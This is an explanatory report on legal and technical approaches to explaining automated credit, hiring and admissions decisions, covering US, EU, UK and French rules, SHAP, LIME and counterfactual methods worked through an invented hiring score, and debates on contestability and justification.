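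The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment, where people who just passed average 25, and 30 points for income, where they average 32. The shortfall is 15 points on employment and 2 on income, so the notice would name employment first. This method is in effect an early form of feature attribution, and it works well for a scorecard that adds up points. It is less clear what to do when the effect of one input depends on the others.

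The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. The lender must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it does not have to defend that reason.

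The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees this law, issued two circulars on how the law applies to complex models. In 2022 the bureau said that a lender cannot use its algorithm's opacity as an excuse for not giving reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest box on the sample form if that box doesn't reflect the true reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

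After the withdrawal, the statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific principal reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to understand, and applicants can still sue. But the bureau no longer tells lenders that a vague reason drawn from a complex model is unlawful, and a lender that gives one has less to fear from the bureau.

### Hiring and firing

No general US federal law gives rejected job applicants the same right to reasons. Two job seekers are suing for a more limited right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report, such as a background check, must first give the applicant a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that the assessments Eightfold's recruitment software makes of applicants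 are also consumer reports.

The suit differs from the one against Workday, which alleges discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* need to show only that the law entitled them to see what the software produced, not that it treated anyone unfairly. If they win, an applicant could discover that the vendor had the wrong job history on file, but she would not necessarily learn why the employer thought job history was important.

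Colorado has passed a law specifically for automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The governor signed it in May 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers employment, credit, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It applies when the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, even if the software does not make the decision alone.

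Within 30 days of a bad outcome, the organisation must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played. On request, it must also give the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied these details. The person can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" and can have false data corrected. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so a person whom a hiring filter rates a poor fit on the basis of accurate facts cannot have that rating corrected.

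The Colorado act requires that the reviewer be able to understand the principal factors behind the software's output, its intended use and its material limitations, but does not entitle the applicant to the same information. An applicant who asks for a review may therefore have to argue her case without knowing what counted against her. The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the content of the notices by 1 January 2027, which could narrow this gap. The act also protects trade secrets more strongly than European law does, because a Colorado organisation can withhold them without first showing them to a court or regulator, as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something.

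California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers people who already have a job. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, an employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the decision from other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice that AI was "primarily used", a description of the data about her that the system used, and the name of someone who can explain further.

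That last item, the contact person, is unusual because most of these laws require only a document, and a worker can't ask a document follow-up questions. But the contact person may not be able to answer them, since she may know no more about the software than the worker does.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in October 2025. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips reports that he pointed to state privacy rules that already give employees notice, access and opt-out rights for automated decisions. The firm warns employers that those rules may also require notices in hiring. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that another of the new laws protects doctors' freedom to use their own judgement when clinical software is involved. This protects doctors who want to overrule the software, but helps patients only indirectly.

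Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to inform works councils, which represent workers collectively, of the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment. A council can compare many cases and hire an expert, which a single applicant can hardly do. This requirement is close to Lazar's recommendation to explain the whole system to people who can hold those in charge responsible.

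### The British regulator's six types

The fullest official list of what an explanation might contain is guidance, which organisations are free to ignore. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law there, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It describes six types of explanation, illustrated here with a hiring filter:

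- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision in plain language, such as too little experience of managing staff.
- *Responsibility*: who built and runs the filter, and whom to ask for a human review.
- *Data*: what information went into this decision and into building the model.
- *Fairness*: what the employer did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this applicant like similar ones.
- *Safety and performance*: how accurate and reliable the filter is, and how the employer checks this.
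- *Impact*: how the employer has considered the filter's effects on applicants and on society.

The ICO advises organisations to choose among the six types of explanation based on the setting and what is at stake, and to put the most relevant types first. It doesn't expect every organisation to give all six to everyone. It also distinguishes explaining the outcome of one person's case from explaining the process, which means showing that the organisation designed and ran the system properly.

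### What the rules leave out

The table compares the binding rules.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which others draw strongly | The procedure and principles applied to her data; the significance and expected consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role; the main elements of the decision |
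| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals of credit, with or without software | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Bad outcomes that software materially influenced | The decision and the software's role; on request, details of the product and the kinds of data |
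| California SB 947 | Firing or discipline based primarily on software | That the employer used it, the employee data involved, and whom to ask |

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to tell people how confident the system was. An applicant who missed the threshold by one point can receive the same notice as one who missed it by fifty, although the first has a much better reason to ask for a review. The rules also don't expressly entitle applicants to know how often the system is wrong about people like them.

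Information about a system's reliability often exists. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to tell deployers how accurate it is. In Colorado, developers must tell the organisations that buy their software about its known limitations and the circumstances in which nobody should use it. Neither duty requires the organisation to pass this information on to applicants or patients. This is partly reasonable, because employers and hospitals can act on an error rate, while most applicants have never had to read one. But an employer that knows its filter is unreliable for people with unusual careers can reject such a person and send a lawful notice that doesn't mention the problem.

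The law also doesn't require an explanation to justify the criteria. Vredenburgh's argument would entitle people to know the decision rule and the main reasons for having it. But an American lender can meet its duty with the words "age of automobile", and D&B could in principle meet its own by explaining accurately how it used CK's address, without saying why an address should affect anyone's phone contract. A court may force an employer to defend a criterion if an applicant sues for discrimination, but the applicant must first suspect the criterion, find a lawyer and show that it harms a protected group.

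### Do organisations comply?

There is little systematic evidence on whether people receive the explanations these laws require, partly because several of the laws are so new. CK's case is discouraging, since more than five years after she won in an Austrian court, the CJEU was still deciding what the company had to tell her. Few people would pursue a claim for that long over a €10 contract. But one case doesn't show how often companies respond properly to requests for an explanation.

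Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) counted these audits and notices, though not explanations. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted neither broke the law, because it may not have used such tools, and employers themselves judge whether the law covers what they use.

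The city's enforcement has not made up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Colorado is taking a similar risk by leaving enforcement to its attorney general and giving individuals no right to sue under the act. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, plans a joint action on recruitment for 2027. If the authorities ask employers for the explanations they have sent to rejected applicants, the results could show whether the standard set in CK's case has changed what employers tell them.

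## What can feature scores and counterfactuals tell a rejected person?

To explain a rejection, an organisation has to turn a model's output into a statement about one person. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), feature attributions are becoming a standard tool for this, partly because of the GDPR and the AI Act. Counterfactual explanations are the main alternative.

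An invented hiring screen makes it easy to see what each method does. The employer gives every applicant a score:

(2 × years of experience) + (3 × test mark out of 10) − months of career gap

The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 30. The average applicant has five years' experience, a test mark of 8 and a two-month gap, and scores 32. One applicant has four years' experience, a test mark of 9 and a six-month gap. She scores 8 + 27 − 6 = 29, so the employer rejects her. The formula is simple enough to explain without special software, so we can check the methods against the right answer.

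### Dividing up the score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In SHAP the features take the place of the people. The method starts from the average score of 32 and swaps in the rejected applicant's own values one at a time, noting how far each swap moves the score. In many models the effect of a swap depends on which swaps came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature *i* is the sum, over every group *S* of the other features, of

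[ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in the group *S*. v(S) is the average score when the features in *S* have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The calculation for the career gap follows.

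| Features already swapped in | Weight | Score before the gap | Score after the gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 32 | 28 | −4 |
| Experience | 1/6 | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Test mark | 1/6 | 35 | 31 | −4 |
| Experience and test mark | 1/3 | 33 | 29 | −4 |

The gap's share is therefore −4. The same procedure gives −2 for experience and +3 for the test mark, and the three shares account for the whole difference between 32 and 29. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a shortcut for formulas that just add up their inputs, as this one does, which is multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between the person's value and the average.

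Three features form eight groups, but the 66 inputs of the sepsis model would form about 74 quintillion. A common version called KernelSHAP therefore tries a sample of the groups and estimates the shares by regression, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains.

The shares also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of comparison group. Suppose the employer compares her with applicants who only just passed, and who average three years' experience, a test mark of 9 and a three-month gap, which gives a score of 30. The shares are now +2 for experience, 0 for the test mark and −3 for the gap. Changing the comparison group alone has made her four years of experience count for her instead of against her.

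The sign of a share is therefore a poor guide to what a person should do. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example where one feature's share is −3 or +12 depending on the comparison group, but raising that feature would lower the person's score either way. How an employer records the data can matter too, because grouping ages into bands can make age look more or less important.

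### Fitting a line nearby

LIME approximates the model only around one applicant. It generates applicants similar to her, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. For the hiring screen, LIME would recover the weights 2, 3 and −1 for every applicant. She would learn that each month of gap lowers the score by one point, but not that her own gap lowered her score by four points compared with the average applicant.

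Most real models are not linear, so LIME's formula only approximates them. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. When a simple additive formula had produced the data, LIME's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, and SHAP's had 0.64. When the effect of some inputs depended on others, the correlations fell to 0.23 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, and LIME assigned 63 percent of the total importance to inputs that were pure noise. Some of this may be due to the models, which fitted their training data perfectly but were right on only 84 percent of new cases. They may have been using some of the noise, and a faithful explanation would then have to include it.

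### Finding an applicant who passed

A counterfactual search tries altered versions of a rejected application and, of those that pass, reports the one closest to the original. With one more year of experience the applicant would score 31, and with a gap one month shorter she would score exactly 30. One more mark on the test would also be enough, even though SHAP already counts her test result in her favour.

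The smallest of these changes depends on how the program compares a year with a month. One common method divides each change by how much that feature usually varies among applicants. If experience typically varies by four years and gaps by two months, a year is a quarter of the usual variation and a month is half, so the program reports experience. If gaps typically vary by twelve months, it reports the gap.

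Someone at the employer or the vendor has to choose which explanation to give the applicant, and their interests may differ from hers. Telling her that she needed one more year of experience sounds reasonable, but telling her that a career gap one month shorter would have been enough might prompt her to ask why the employer penalises people for having a baby. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" for choosing the true explanations that suit the decision maker.

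### Does SHAP credit the wrong features?

The hiring formula is an easy case for SHAP because each month of employment gap lowers the score by one point, whatever else is on the application. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that in models whose features interact, SHAP can assign importance to features that did not matter and none to the one that did.

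Their smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, changing only the second leaves the output at 1. But SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Swapping in the first input before the second raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Swapping in the second input first raises the average to 1.25, and adding the first input then lowers it by 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel out. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example, in which SHAP ranked an irrelevant input first, depended on the threshold that turned a score into a decision. The example here has no threshold, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models whose outputs change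 smoothly.

One defence of SHAP, which they quote and reject, is that it has proved useful in practice. It has contributed to discoveries reported in leading journals, and other papers had cited the original SHAP paper more than 34,000 times by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour. That is true, but a record of useful discoveries is some evidence that the method often works well enough for research.

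A better defence is that SHAP and its critics measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that users had been promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence. Strictly, that promise covers only features that never affect any output, and the second input does affect the output whenever the first is 0. SHAP also divides the difference from the average correctly. So the defence succeeds mathematically, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant much, because she will naturally read a zero as "this made no difference to me".

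*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) takes the middle position that some common readings of SHAP are sound if the model adds up its inputs, and that SHAP values become informative if they stay stable among similar people. An employer could check whether these conditions hold before sending anyone a SHAP chart.

The critics also want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) redefines v(S) as 1 if the features in *S* alone guarantee the outcome, and 0 if they don't. The first input in the small example then gets all the credit. In the hiring screen, a big enough change to any one feature could reverse the rejection, so each gets a third. The applicant can learn from these scores that the rejection depended on all three facts, but no longer that her test mark was above average and her gap was long.

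Létoffé and colleagues compared the two definitions on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 (the top features differ completely) to 1 (the rankings match). They report essentially no correlation, but their average scores range from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The comparison shows that the choice of definition often matters, but not which definition gives people the more useful explanation.

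### True reasons and useless advice

A counterfactual can be true of the model without offering recourse. The applicant can't go back and shorten her gap, so "one month shorter" gives her nothing to act on. Changing one feature can also change another. If she left work for three months to study and raised her test result by one mark, she would gain three points for the mark, lose three for the longer gap, and still score 29. Huang and Grote report that researchers have therefore proposed recommending actions, taking all their effects into account, instead of changes to single features.

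Sometimes a decision has several independent reasons, each enough on its own. Suppose the employer also rejects everyone without a driving licence, and the applicant has none. The employer could tell her, accurately, that her score was too low, and she could spend a year gaining experience and then be rejected again because she has no licence.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests how often explanations written by language models have this fault. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home they could live in. Either fact rules them out. A model explained that their assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family got their assets under the limit and reapplied, they would be refused because of the home.

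Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into programs that could check any application exactly. Four of the sets control access to computer systems, and the others cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar drew 420 refusals from these programs, half of them with more than one reason, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not the request itself, could reverse the refusal. When a refusal has several reasons, citing one is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven rule sets, citing only one reason, whichever it was, would fail for at least 95 percent of the possible refusals that had more than one.

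On refusals of this kind, five leading commercial models passed 92 to 99 percent of the time, while 11 small open models passed 23 to 70 percent of the time. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84 percent. Checking whether the stated reasons were true identified the failed explanations no better than chance. Of the explanations that included at least one complete, correct reason, 37 percent would still have left the person refused.

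Prompting models to list every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Prompting three small models to state what the person should change did not help. When Arunkumar followed their advice exactly as written, it worked only 17 to 21 percent of the time, because advice can identify the right facts but suggest the wrong changes to them.

The rules in the study are simplified, and a language model identified the facts cited in each explanation. People who checked 200 of the explanations reached the same verdict in 95 percent of cases. The logical point does not depend on these details, and it applies to American credit notices. A short list of principal reasons suits a scorecard, where a borrower can make up lost points elsewhere, but not a set of rules any one of which is enough for a refusal.

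For some people, no advice will work. In 86 percent of the possible public housing refusals with several reasons, facts that applicants cannot change were enough to rule them out. This figure counts combinations of facts, not real families. An honest explanation would tell these applicants that nothing they can do will help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations include this.

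### Proving that the decision was wrong

An applicant who contests a decision believes the employer was wrong about her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would show that the employer was wrong by its own standards. They call a decision *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the employer cares about, such as whether she would do the job well, and *epistemically correct* if her true features warrant it, given how much risk of error the employer accepts. A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, because a fair estimate can still turn out wrong.

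They also define two weaker kinds of error, which may affect only people similar to the applicant. The table lists all four levels, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact that matters | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features warrant | Incorrect feature values; predictive multiplicity |
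| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

People usually spot a suspicious explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb, such as "similar people should get the same decision". Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the rule is right, a conflict with a counterfactual shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere nearby.

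A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50 percent, but its model estimates weak applicants' chances at twice their true value. One borrower has a true chance of 20 percent, gets an estimate of 40 percent and is rejected. A very similar borrower with a true chance of 26 percent gets an estimate of 52 percent and is approved. The first borrower can fairly complain that the lender treated them differently from the second. But the mistake was approving the second borrower, and correcting it would not get the first one a loan.

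Any cut-off separates some people who are almost identical, even if the model is perfect. If the cut-off is 30, a rejected applicant who scored 29 can point to someone who scored 30 and passed, so a near miss is weak evidence of error by itself.

A rule of thumb for LIME is that a feature should push the result in a particular direction. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found a rejected applicant whom it would have approved if he had asked to borrow slightly more, 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also showed a larger loan helping him, which is odd. The model could have the direction wrong and still be right to reject him, so the result is a better reason to distrust the model as a whole than to dispute this one rejection. The model got 68 percent of test cases right, slightly worse than approving everyone would have done, since about 70 percent of the people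 in the records were good risks.

These proofs are about reversing a decision. Huang and Grote ask only that an explanation give enough evidence to trigger a review. An explanation as odd as the German one might still meet that lower standard.

### Evidence that could overturn a rejection

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an *incorrect feature value*. Suppose the rejected applicant's gap was two months, but someone typed six. Her true score is 8 + 27 − 2 = 33, and she should have had an interview. Neither SHAP nor a counterfactual search will detect the mistake, because both take the record as given. SHAP still assigns −4 to the gap, and the program may still recommend another year of experience.

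She might notice the error by luck, for example if the employer told her that she would have passed with a five-month gap. Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask them whether the records are correct. Once the applicant proves the true figure, the employer can hardly refuse to rerun the formula without casting doubt on it.

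*Neglected overruling evidence* is a fact outside the model that would change the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts Yaojun will have chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The model may be accurate in general and his record may contain no mistakes, but the usual pattern does not apply to him.

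Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker uses it perfectly. Real recruiters don't use evidence perfectly, and if applicants choose what extra evidence to send, some will make a better case than others. These problems are a reason to set rules for using such evidence, but a poor reason to ignore a diagnosis that explains why the prediction is wrong.

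The remaining kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that models with the same overall accuracy disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when building a model, such as the random numbers that start its training, and different choices can produce such disagreements. Suppose a second formula for the hiring screen predicts good employees just as well but takes off only half a point for each month of gap. The rejected applicant would score 32 and get an interview.

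One proposal is to train a sample of equally good models and tell each applicant how many would reject her. If 60 out of 100 would reject her and 40 would accept her, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. The chance is 40 percent if she should be rejected and 60 percent if she should be accepted.

That figure describes the process of picking a model. It doesn't mean that this rejection has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, because if rejection is the correct answer, the employer is right. But given the split, the employer needs some reason for relying on this model rather than one of the 40 that would have accepted her. If it has none, the applicant has a strong case for a human review, though perhaps not for an automatic interview.

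Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already give people a right to all three kinds of evidence. They acknowledge that such a right would burden employers and lenders, who would have to train extra models, reveal how their systems behave and read what people send in. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling did not recognise nearly so broad a right.

### Discrimination

A decision can also be accurate and discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside, but Huang and Grote count them among the main reasons to contest a decision. A counterfactual can be powerful evidence for such an objection. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected applicant who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. A program that reports only the smallest change that would have reversed the decision might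 mention just the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it is not the smallest change.

Finding a counterfactual that changes the decision may take many attempts. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. There are 1,023 ways to change one or more of ten yes-or-no characteristics.

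Even a complete check could miss discrimination that works through another feature. The hiring screen doesn't use sex, so changing an applicant's sex would leave her score at 29. If her six-month gap was maternity leave, removing the gap is a more revealing test, and it would raise her score to 35. This doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but it gives her a specific rule to challenge.

### Letting people test the model themselves

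Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The rejected applicant could enter a gap of two months, or no gap, and see the result. She would no longer be limited to an explanation the employer chose, and she could use facts about herself that the employer doesn't know. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar, mainly so that people can see whether correcting an error would change the decision.

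Knowing what to ask is difficult. Yaojun, for example, would need to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote suggest using Vredenburgh's free experts as case workers who help people choose their questions. A case worker who had seen many complaints about the same model would have a better idea of where it tends to go wrong. Huang and Grote also suggest that organisations publish a summary of the features their models rely on most.

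The number of questions must be limited because the answers can reveal how the model works. If the hiring screen returned exact scores, the applicant could work out the whole formula from her own score and three well-chosen questions. Working out a complex model would take far more questions, but repeated questions could still expose trade secrets or private information about other people. Applicants who understand a model can also game it, and Huang and Grote worry that people who are already privileged will find this easiest.

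Counterfactual explanations are therefore much more expensive than they first appear. A program can produce one for almost nothing, but case workers need salaries, and someone has to review the decisions that people challenge. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable, but they point out that cheaper alternatives, such as having independent bodies check that a model is safe, give the rejected person no part in correcting the decision.

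## Must an explanation justify the decision as well as describe it?

The applicant rejected by the hiring screen can learn that her six-month career gap lowered her score, and that a five-month gap would have got her an interview. She still doesn't know why the employer counts career gaps, or whether it should. Several recent papers argue that an account of a decision is inadequate unless it answers questions like these. They disagree about whether a justification can replace a description of how the decision was made or must be based on one.

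### Reaching a decision and defending it

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone came to an idea (the context of discovery) from the grounds for accepting it (the context of justification). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring. A judge's mood or prejudice may affect a ruling, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law, and nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks that technical explanations often give borrowers something like that record. A court that follows an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided, and by the same reasoning a bank that buys a credit score should not just pass the score on.

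Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the company complies with the duty on paper but the borrower gets nothing she can use. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it comes from lawyers rather than borrowers disputing a refusal. In earlier studies, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to its classification. Tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they normally worked with.

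Górski argues that a proper justification sets out the facts of the case and the applicable law and contract terms, and shows how they support the result. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, organisations should explain why they consider each category of data relevant, which partly meets this standard. Górski also interprets the Consumer Credit Directive as requiring justification. The directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. That interpretation seems strained, because a bank can describe how a low income affected its decision without defending the income limit.

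Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and wants a free test. His reason explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They also imagine a fully transparent system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Patients who understood this system perfectly would trust it less.

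The argument so far shows only that an explanation is not enough. Babic and colleagues also conclude that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, provided its use is justifiable. They compare the decision subject to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not the judge's private motives.

Another of their examples makes that conclusion hard to accept. A hundred patients are waiting for kidneys. The first 50 places on the list go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend even this order if it came from a random draw. But a fair draw would put all the white patients first only about once in 10^29 attempts, so nobody should accept that defence without a record of the draw. The justification depends on a claim about how the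 decision was made, and only a faithful explanation can support that claim. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

### What decision subjects need

Kolarova and Schmude argue that an explanation should justify a decision as well as describe it, and they make three claims in support. The first is that people treat a decision system as having purposes of its own and acting for the institution behind it, so they ask why the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. A chart of feature scores does not show why the outcome is right.

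Their second claim is that justifications affect whether people accept or contest a decision, and how they contest it. As evidence they cite a project by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which people affected by a food-donation system helped decide how much weight it gave to income, travel time and access to food. The participants became more willing to accept even decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. But unlike rejected job applicants, they had helped set the priorities, and having a say may have mattered more to them than hearing the reasons.

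The third claim is that developers and managers may choose more carefully if they know they will have to defend their goals in public. Outsiders can also compare a stated goal with the record. Kolarova and Schmude think that if an organisation says its system ignores race but a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review.

Kolarova and Schmude propose four design principles. A justification should be *normative* (it states the values behind the system), *argumentative* (it includes more than one point of view), *challengeable* (it invites disagreement) and *relational* (it suits the relationship between the institution and the person). They illustrate these with two sheets for jobseekers about a system that Austria's public employment agency planned to use to rate their chances of finding work. One sheet gives arguments on both sides of whether a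 wrong rating could harm jobseekers. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency says guided the design. Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a further sheet on whether the agency lives up to these principles, and without it the list would be little more than advertising. They offer the sheets as illustrations and did not test them on jobseekers.

### University admissions in France

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, apply a more elaborate theory to a real system. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. Habermas distinguished kinds of rational action, including the exchange of arguments to seek agreement. Perelman held that an argument succeeds when it gains its audience's reasoned agreement. On the paper's account, a justification gives people reasons they could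 reasonably accept, even if the outcome is bad for them.

French universities were traditionally open to everyone who passed the school-leaving examination. From 2009 a national platform called APB assigned places, and universities often drew lots between equally good candidates in crowded subjects such as medicine and law. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the lotteries had no legal basis. "You lost the draw" was a simple and faithful explanation of the decision, but it was not a lawful reason to refuse someone a place.

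Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. Applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them, universities assess the applications by their own criteria, and an algorithm matches applicants to places. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) points out that the government published Parcoursup's code while universities could keep their local selection rules confidential. The public could therefore study how the matching worked, but not why a university ranked one applicant above another.

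About 23,000 rejected applicants a year appeal to the regional education authorities. Others write directly to universities, and a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 such requests a year. Some universities answer with standard letters. Tajouri and colleagues sort the attempts to explain and justify rejections into four models.

| Model | What an explanation reports | What a justification appeals to | What happened in France |
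|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the system works | Scientific and technical standards | The ministry explained the algorithm; applicants wanted advice on where to apply |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that guided the design | Norms the system meets, whether or not its designers had them in mind | The designers pointed to the law; applicants believed that good students deserve their choice |
| Expressive | The designers' motives and values | Values the person shares | The ministry valued efficient matching; families found it dehumanising |
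| Communicative | The system's workings, adjusted through dialogue until the person understands | Reasons that both sides have argued over | Hardly any dialogue took place |

In the norm-oriented row, Parcoursup's designers could truthfully say that the system complied with the law, but few applicants disputed that. The applicants wanted to know why good marks had not earned them a place, and the answer was that too many people with good marks had applied. A head of psychology admitted that very good candidates might miss out, and described selecting by grades alone as "more practical and more protective for teaching teams".

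The worst case comes from Monmaster, the platform for master's degrees. According to research by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, cited by Tajouri and colleagues, the rules forbid selecting master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said it did so anyway. The platform then recorded rejected applicants as "satisfactory" and successful ones as "excellent". One applicant with a very respectable record and internships with notaries felt that her plan to become a notary had counted for nothing. The label did not give her the true reason for the decision, or any reason she could contest.

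Tajouri and colleagues conclude that dialogue is the most promising remedy, but concede that universities lack the staff for it. The case illustrates their framework but does not test it, because no university tried a better justification to see whether applicants responded differently. The applicants who appeal are also not typical. Many have strong records and well-educated parents. In a 2019 survey, only 27 percent of students called Parcoursup unfair. Some of those who appeal would probably reject any justification for denying them a place.

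Judging a justification by whether its recipient could accept it is also problematic, because people can accept bad reasons and reject good ones. An applicant who trusts her university may accept the word "satisfactory" as a justification. Tajouri and colleagues require assent after reasoned deliberation, which helps, but someone still has to decide whether the deliberation was good enough.

### The hiring rejection, rewritten

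A justification for the applicant with the career gap might read as follows. The employer, the job and the records are invented.

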